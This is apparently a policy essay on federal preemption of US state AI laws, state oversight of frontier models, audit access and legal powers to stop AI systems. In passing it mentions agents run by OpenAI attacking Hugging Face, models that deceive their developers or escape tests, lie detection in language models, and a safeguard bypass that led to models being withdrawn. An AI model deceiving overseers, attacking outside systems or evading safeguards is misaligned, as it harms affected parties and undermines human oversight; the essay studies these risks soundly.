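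Under the current test, a state law that favours local businesses over outsiders is almost always invalid. A law that treats both alike normally stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits, a standard from a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*. The justices in the pork case disagreed about how to apply this standard, and some doubted that judges can weigh a company's costs against a moral or safety benefit.

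The companion laws should pass. They apply equally to chatbot companies in San Francisco and Austin, and an operator can show an hourly reminder in Washington without showing it in Texas. The burden argument is somewhat stronger against the frontier laws, because a developer can't train a separate model for each state. But SB 53 mostly requires the developer to publish and follow its own plan, which costs very little compared with training the model. A state law that dictated how to train every model would be much more vulnerable.

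### Two attempts in Congress fail

The first serious attempt at preemption was a moratorium that Republicans tried to put in the 2025 budget bill. The House version would have lasted ten years. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that the original provision would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws without replacing those laws with any federal rule. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025.

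In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans then considered adding a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Some of them wanted to protect states' power to shield children and prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The party left the block out in December, and Trump signed his executive order on the 11th.

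The Senate vote shows that few senators were willing to block state AI laws without putting federal protections in their place. Some of the 99 who rejected the moratorium could still support a national standard that preempts state laws.

### What the December order produced

In the order, Trump assigned tasks to four agencies and asked two of his advisers to prepare legislation. Most of the deadlines fell on 11 March 2026, and Jung found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

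| Who | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | Set it up on 9 January; joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws and make those states ineligible for some broadband money | Had published neither the list nor the funding notice by 22 June |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models that displaces state ones | Was still waiting in June for Commerce's list, which starts its clock |
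| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception displaces state laws that alter truthful AI output | Proposed a statement on 1 July |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | Released a framework on 20 March |

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement entirely.

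Jung counts this as the task force's first victory, but it set no useful precedent. The state had already agreed to the pause, and it replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled on the claims. The suit wasn't the only reason for the rewrite. Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the act from the start, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025. The department doesn't appear to have sued over any companion law or frontier law. Jung says it would also be harder for the department to bring its own case, because in Colorado it could rely on a private company that had already sued.

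The FTC has a more unusual theory, based on the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which it enforces. It argues that if a state forced an AI company to make its model's truthful answers less accurate, the company would have to deceive its customers, so the federal ban would override the state law. In the proposed statement, the FTC applies this argument to laws like Colorado's, which it calls "impliedly preempted to the extent" that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

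EPIC's response that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law is too sweeping, because an agency's binding rule can displace state law if Congress gave the agency the necessary power. But a policy statement only explains how an agency understands the law, and a judge is free to disagree. Even if judges accepted the theory, it would hardly affect the behaviour rules, because a chatbot that tells users it is an AI is telling the truth, and a rule against posing as a therapist prevents deception.

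The order's exception for child safety is narrower than most accounts suggest. Trump told his advisers not to recommend that Congress preempt lawful state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits and broadband money have no such exception. The administration has nevertheless acted as if the exception covered them too, and states have relied on that. The order would not stop the task force from challenging Adam's Law, and the case for exempting the companion laws' protections for adults is even weaker.

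### Pressure on the states

The White House has had more success persuading politicians than judges. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes how the White House lobbied state legislators and warned them about federal money. Despite the title, this was not preemption in the legal sense, because legislators could have ignored the pressure.

Tennessee is the clearest case. State Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, sponsored a bill that covered both frontier models and companion chatbots. On 24 March he told a committee that the bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models and left the chatbot rules in place.

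In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that the state might lose $900 million in federal broadband funding. Frontier AI bills in Utah, Florida and Nebraska stalled or shrank under federal pressure. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) adds that the funding threat led Virginia's legislators to hold back, although the Commerce Department had not yet named any onerous laws. The department's missed deadline for naming them may have made the threat more effective, because legislators could not be sure which bills were safe.

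Bills on companion chatbots passed largely without federal interference, because child safety was popular in both parties and the White House had little to gain from defending chatbots that flirt with teenagers. Nebraska's legislators passed a chatbot law in April of the same year that their frontier AI bill stalled.

It is hard to know how many frontier bills the White House stopped, because most state bills fail anyway and the industry was lobbying against many of them. The three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. New York finished its law and Illinois passed its own after Trump issued his order. His pressure seems to have worked mainly on Republicans, who had more to lose by defying him.

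### What the federal proposals would displace

In its March 2026 framework, the White House called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". That phrase could cover almost any law a company dislikes, so its effect would depend on how Congress defined it. The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would override state laws conflicting with it.

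#### The Great American AI Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how companies deploy and use AI. An explanatory document from Trahan's office named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws the draft would "federalize". It also listed California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks.

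The companion laws would mostly have survived, because they regulate the product that people use. But some of their duties, such as those on flattery, mostly affect training. A company that both trains and operates its chatbot could have argued that a rule against excessive praise regulates development.

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states warned of such arguments in a letter reported in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. They predicted that the industry would use the clause in court against laws the clause's sponsors never meant to displace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

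#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July. Their new bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly protects state laws on minors, including those on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls. It also preserves general laws, most rules on deployment and states' rules for their own use of AI. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the frontier laws of the same three states as the target.

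In return, the country would get federal rules stricter than California's in several ways. For example, a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content of safety frameworks | Ten subjects, no minimum standard | Minimum requirements set by regulation |
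| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable without any injury |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Temporary federal emergency orders |

Under the changed definition of loss of control, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face incident, even though nobody was hurt.

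Under the bill, a "large" developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over three years. As in California, a well-funded new laboratory with no sales would therefore be exempt from the duties of large developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, organised a letter to Senate leaders in September asking for binding federal standards that leave stronger state laws in force. The group also objects that the FRONTIER Act's clause would take effect immediately, has no end date, and might reach ordinary consumer safety laws. The first objection is a good one, because the market for the independent organisations that would verify developers' safety work could take years to develop, and states would lose their own rules in the meantime. Congress could easily fix this by keeping state laws in force until the federal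 system is running.

The bill's wording also partly supports the worry about consumer laws. The clauses on transparency and audits refer to catastrophic risk, but the clause on incidents covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the "material failure of a safety mitigation". Suppose a state required OpenAI to report each time ChatGPT's suicide safeguards failed with an adult. OpenAI could argue that only the federal government may demand such reports, because it trains the model as well as operating the chatbot and so counts as a developer. The state could answer that the clause's heading refers to frontier AI and that another clause preserves consumer protection law. The state would probably win, but adding the word "catastrophic" to the clause on incidents would avoid the dispute.

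The word "new" is also ambiguous. The sponsors plainly want to displace SB 53, which is already in force, but California could argue that the law's duties are not new.

State attorneys general could still request developers' reports and sue for penalties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued in an earlier document that shared enforcement would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But under the bill's section on independent verification, a state's lawsuit must pause if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, so a slow federal case could hold up the states. The verifiers would also be immune from almost all claims under state law if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe.

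At least one former critic, the consumer group Public Knowledge, now backs the bill because the narrower clause leaves states' authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection intact, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

#### The November proposals

On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed what she calls "floor preemption", in which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. Jacobs, a Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican,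 said it would leave room for her state to set its own safeguards.

Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but a loss of control counts there only if it causes death or injury. A federal law might allow more time and cover many more incidents. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it would have no obvious way to rank them. If it compared them one provision at a time, developers would have to combine the broader federal definition with New York's shorter deadline. That is workable, but it would preserve some of the patchwork that companies want Congress to remove.

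| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws | Few |
| White House framework, March 2026 | AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | Child safety, if it followed the December order |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | General laws and rules on deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules on deployment, protection of minors |
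| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal act | More protective laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal act | Stronger protections |

#### Bills on children and chatbots

Child-safety bills such as the KIDS Act and the CHATBOT Act could affect the companion laws far more than any frontier bill would, because they concern the same users. Their effect would depend on how they define the state laws they displace. If they displaced only state laws that *conflict* with federal law, California could probably keep its two-hour daily limit for children alongside a looser federal rule, since a company can obey both. California would lose the limit if the bills displaced every state law *relating to* the same subject.

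The Supreme Court has read such wording broadly in airline law. In 1978 Congress barred states from making rules relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services". The Court held in 1992 that this stopped state attorneys general from using consumer protection law against misleading fare advertisements. A federal chatbot statute with similar wording could threaten the states' lawsuits against OpenAI as well as the companion laws.

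### One national rule or many experiments?

The case for a national rule is strongest for the development of frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan write in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks "don't stop at state lines". A developer trains one model at great expense and sells it everywhere, so every state's training rules would apply to the same model. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons scientists who can judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and no state has anything comparable.

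Supporters of state laws can answer that Congress is already learning from them. The FRONTIER Act uses California's computing threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk, but drops the injury requirement that made SB 53 weak in the Hugging Face case. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had fewer state provisions to copy and less evidence of their flaws.

Opponents of preemption can also point to a case where it went wrong. After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food in 2014, Congress barred such state laws and set a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Vermont's rule was flawed, since most experts saw no added risk in the food, but the case shows that Congress can replace state rules with a weak national standard.

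Congress could compromise on frontier AI as it did on car emissions. In 1967 it overrode state limits on vehicle pollution but let California seek permission to set its own, and manufacturers adapted to the two standards. A similar AI law could allow one stricter state standard that other states could copy, which would preserve some competition between regulators without exposing developers to fifty sets of rules.

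The argument for uniformity is much weaker for companion chatbots, since one product can already satisfy most of the twelve state laws. States also disagree on questions with little evidence, such as whether hourly reminders help. If Congress picked one interval now, researchers would lose the chance to compare different intervals. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that state laws had not created the chaos of conflicting rules that people feared. States have passed many more laws since then, but the three frontier laws closely resemble one another.

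Congress should therefore set strong federal duties for frontier developers and leave companion chatbots to the states, perhaps with a federal minimum for crisis referrals and AI notices. A single standard for frontier models is worth having only if it is at least as strict as the state laws it overrides.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September. Unless Congress passes it in the next few weeks, it will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

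A federal ceiling on state AI laws now has little chance of passing. By June, the House Democrats' commission on AI had already said the Great American AI Act draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and one of its leaders, Valerie Foushee, had denounced all efforts to preempt states. Some conservatives also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

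A federal floor, which states could exceed, has a better chance in the House, but most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. It would then need Trump's signature, and he has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard that overrides state laws. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which Democrats can't reach without many Republican votes. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but says the election could still bring a federal standard.

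The most likely compromise is a narrow one. Trump would get a single national rule for frontier developers, and Democrats would get audits, penalties and a guarantee that state laws on children and consumers stay in force. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to that. But opponents of preemption have less reason to compromise than its supporters, because all the state laws stay in force as long as Congress does nothing.

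Trump can also keep using the December order. Congress can't repeal it without his signature, although Democrats could try to defund the task force in a spending bill that he would find hard to veto. When state legislative sessions open in January, Republican legislators who want frontier AI rules will still have to weigh the risk of losing federal money.

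## Can state law oversee frontier AI if Congress does not act?

While Congress is deadlocked, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are the only American statutes written to prevent AI catastrophes. How much they can do depends on what information the states get about the models, whether state staff can evaluate it, whether officials can order a company to change or stop what it is doing, and how far the laws apply outside each state.

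### What the states can find out

Officials in California and New York learn about frontier models almost entirely from the companies that develop them. Anyone can read the published frameworks and model reports, and state officials also receive incident reports and summaries of the risks of internal use. New York's act, *S. 8828*, requires its new office to review incident reports but gives it no right to enter a laboratory, query an unreleased model or see raw test results. California's law gives officials no such rights either. An attorney general can subpoena documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

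What an auditor needs depends on what the state wants to check. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size. More queries and a larger auditor helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internal signals was decisive in catching a developer that passed off the answer to one query as the answer to another. In detecting lies by language models, most of the improvement came from the first layer of internal access.

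The misreporting test used small classifiers, and the largest language model in the lie test had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models. But they suggest that an official who can only chat with a model could measure how often it flatters children but would struggle to tell whether it deceives its developer. Deception is the only kind of incident that California and New York require developers to report before it has caused harm.

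Investigators without legal backing get little access. In the one outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Members of Congress have also demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the materials they need, but not until 2028.

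States could make better use of the reports companies already write for other regulators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). New York's office can consider further reporting requirements, so it could probably ask developers for copies of those reports. It can also pass incident reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. States without a frontier law would then at least hear about serious incidents.

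### Staff and budgets

California's governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The money would pay for one channel for incident reports and another for the confidential summaries. The state's Department of Justice, which would take violations to court, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open, so the final figures may differ.

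California proposed two emergency-office staff for the whole frontier AI industry. Two people can receive and file reports, but they can't judge whether a developer properly tested its models' ability to help with biological weapons. That takes scientists who understand both biology and language models. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that the Food and Drug Administration has thousands of scientists, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site at each nuclear plant.

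New York's office has a better source of money, because large developers must pay all its direct and indirect costs, so it doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for funding. But it is starting late. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The office has since opened registration for developers, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

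### The missing power to stop a system

Even a well-informed state could do little in an emergency. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and finds that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service. Nineteen of the forty are American state laws, and only one of those contains such a requirement.

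That law, California's AI Transparency Act, covers labelling. If a business licenses an AI system and alters it so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning of the change. The attorney general can sue to enforce this, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The other state laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to report a dangerously deceptive model, but neither lets an official interrupt that model during or after the incident. Perez's list omits Illinois's frontier law, which mainly adds a yearly audit.

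Perez also leaves out general legal remedies, which give states somewhat more power than the survey suggests. In California and New York, the attorney general can ask a court to forbid unlawful business practices. If a developer promised in its framework to keep a dangerous model offline and then released it, a judge might order the company to keep its promise. Judges can issue temporary orders within days. But the state would need evidence it mostly doesn't have, and these laws don't help when a model is dangerous but its developer has broken no rule.

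New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. According to Spangler, Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The act lets the office write rules to implement its existing provisions and consider further reporting requirements, so a kill switch would probably need a new statute.

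A legal power to stop an AI system would also require a practical way to stop it. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these points, and an agent stopped at one may continue through another. If a company shuts down the model, for example, other systems may still carry out instructions the agent has already sent.

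Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% nobody stopped the system. In 632 cases the system could have been stopped but wasn't, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. But for systems that acted with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so this is weak evidence about frontier models. The Hugging Face incident also suggests that the obstacle can be technical. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it, so for most of that time an official with full power to halt the agents would not have known which company to contact.

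Perez proposes requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop their AI systems, creating emergency power over the infrastructure those systems run on, and giving regulators and evaluators a right to see the evidence. A state could enact the first and third. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and to specify in advance when they would do so. The federal government is better placed to hold emergency power over infrastructure, because one model may run in data centres in several states.

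### What the federal government has used instead

The federal government has already forced a frontier model offline, though not under an AI law. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

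According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked the bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

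No state could have acted this way, because export controls are federal. But the federal government has not published the directive or its legal basis, so outsiders can't judge whether it was justified or predict when officials will issue another. Export controls are also poorly suited to some of the most serious risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside an American company, so a ban on foreign access would not have stopped them.

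The government also tests models by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order published in June directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. These arrangements have some practical force, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Companies that have just seen a rival lose two models have good reason to agree, but they could refuse without breaking the law.

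On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Perez notes that it does not mention halting a system.

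The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the administration and the companies agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December auditor requirement by signing a contract.

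| | Legal force | What the public can see | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 directive | Binding federal order | Mostly Anthropic's account of it | Under three weeks, but officials could issue another |
| Voluntary testing | None | Announcements of the agreements | As long as both sides want it |
| White House Accord | None | The commitments and deadlines | As long as the companies and the administration want it |
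| State frontier laws | Penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million per violation | Frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports | Until the state repeals them or federal law displaces them |

Of these, state law is the weakest in an emergency but the most dependable otherwise. It could also make some of the voluntary promises binding. If a company includes its accord commitments in the framework it publishes under state law, the state can penalise it for breaking them, though companies may leave them out to avoid that risk.

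### Do chatbot rules prepare states to oversee frontier AI?

States have far more practice overseeing chatbots than frontier models, but some of what they learn also applies to frontier models. Colorado's officials are working out how to define a valid test and a meaningful error rate. Adam's Law will create steady work for AI auditors from 2029. Attorneys general are learning how to get records from AI companies and how those companies defend themselves. Iowa's attorney general, for example, has questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and sued it over ChatGPT's effects on children.

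Chatbot laws also give states a little experience with stopping AI services. Perez found that none of the thirteen chatbot statutes in the survey requires an operator to end a conversation. But the survey doesn't include Adam's Law, under which a child's session will end after an hour by default, or Colorado's chatbot act, under which the attorney general has proposed to treat not deploying a service as one of an operator's options.

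Most of the technical work is different, though. A chatbot's log of crisis referrals records only conversations with the public, so it would not show harm from a frontier model that the public has not yet used. For example, the model might escape a test inside the company or act for hours without supervision, or someone might steal its weights. In California, reports on crisis referrals and reports on frontier models go to different offices.

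Legislators in Tennessee and Nebraska kept their chatbot rules but not their frontier rules. This is some evidence that chatbots draw legislators' attention away from frontier safety, but White House pressure on the frontier bills is a better explanation. California and New York regulate chatbots more heavily than almost any other state, and both also have frontier laws.

Enforcing chatbot laws doesn't seem to be taking money from frontier AI oversight either. The California budget agenda lists eight Justice Department positions for SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, and none for SB 243, its companion chatbot law. The attorney general can pay for consumer protection cases from a special fund, but the state has borrowed heavily from it, and the budget projected that its balance would fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in mid-2027.

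Enforcing chatbot laws therefore trains a state's lawyers well but teaches its technical staff much less about frontier risks. States could narrow the gap by hiring a few people who can examine how companies train models and having them work on both chatbot and frontier cases. Their skills would also help an attorney general show that a company had rewarded its chatbot during training for keeping children online.

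### Can one large state set national practice?

States have regulated companies without Congress before, starting with California on data breaches. Its law, which took effect in 2003, was the first state law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals, and at first it notified only about 35,000 Californians. After other states' attorneys general objected, it notified roughly 110,000 more people elsewhere. By 2018 every state had a similar law, and Congress has still not passed a general one.

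According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, car manufacturers opposed California's emissions limits in the early 1960s, then argued that California was a special case and other states needn't follow. They asked for a national standard only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. So California's influence came mostly from the chance that other states would copy it. Vermont's food labels alarmed food companies partly for the same reason. Connecticut and Maine had already passed labelling laws that would take effect once enough other states did the same.

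The publication duties in SB 53 resemble the data-breach law, but their effects reach other states even more easily. A developer publishes one framework for all its customers, and someone in Ohio can read it as easily as someone in California. New York and Illinois have also copied much of the law. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that no state was about to set national policy across AI as a whole. That is still true, but California has since come close to setting national policy on frontier transparency.

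Other states see confidential incident reports only if California or New York passes them on. An order to stop a model, however, might affect people outside the state that issued it. If California could ban a model within its borders and did so, the developer would have to work out which users were in the state, and might withdraw the model nationwide, as Anthropic did when it couldn't identify foreign nationals. People in Texas would then lose access because of a decision by Californian officials. The developer could argue that the ban burdened interstate commerce far more than a duty to publish a document does.

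States have little power over AI developers abroad. New York's act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which on paper includes a Chinese open-weight model running on a server in Buffalo. But New York would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no American office or assets, and nobody, including the federal government, can recall weights that people have already downloaded. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" with such models. The federal government does have more tools than the states, such as controls on chips.

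### Three outcomes

Congress could stay deadlocked, pass a federal floor that leaves stricter state laws in force, or pass a ceiling that displaces them. The table shows what would probably happen to each type of state rule. The last column assumes a broad ceiling that covers chatbots as well as frontier models.

| Family of rule | Stalemate | Federal floor | Broad federal ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
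| Disclosure | States keep different triggers and intervals | Everyone gets a basic notice, and stricter intervals stay | One federal notice replaces them |
| Crisis response | Twelve state protocols, with more likely | Every state gets a basic referral duty, and Oregon's clinical standard stays | One federal protocol replaces them |
| Protection of minors | Courts decide which limits survive | Stricter state limits stay, if courts allow them | Survives only if Congress exempts child safety |
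| Professional roles | Bans in some states, conditional permission in Utah | Bans stay, but Utah may have to tighten its rules | Depends on whether Congress protects state licensing law |
| Frontier safety | Three state laws, with no power to halt a model | Federal duties, with any stricter state duties on top | Federal duties only |

In a stalemate, the states would learn more about frontier AI each year. New York's office starts work under the act in January 2027, and Illinois's first audits follow in 2028. But no official would have clear legal power to halt a dangerous model, and the federal government would keep using export controls and private requests. State legislatures could fill part of that gap by requiring developers to maintain and test a way to shut their models down. The White House would oppose such laws, and Republican states would probably be reluctant to pass them.

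A federal floor would be the best outcome for frontier oversight, especially if it included a federal emergency power. New York has already prepared for one by allowing its office to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then comply by following the federal rule and sending New York copies of its reports. A developer that breaks the federal rule also breaks New York's, so the state could keep enforcing the standard even if a later federal administration lost interest in it.

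For chatbots, a federal floor would help most in states without a companion law, though it would also bind states with weak ones. If Congress adopted a broad definition of a chatbot, general-purpose assistants in Hawaii would be subject to requirements that the state's own law probably doesn't impose. But a floor wouldn't protect stricter state rules, such as New York's ban on flattery, from free-speech challenges.

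The effect of a ceiling depends on how much it covers. A ceiling limited to frontier developers, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would leave the four chatbot families almost untouched. New York's new office would lose most of its work, and California's frontier staff would have little to do unless Congress let states enforce the federal rules. That would be a reasonable trade if the federal regulator had scientists, access to unreleased models and the power to stop one. If Congress passed the ceiling but failed to fund the regulator, the country would have less oversight than it has now, and the states would have to rebuild their offices before they could help.
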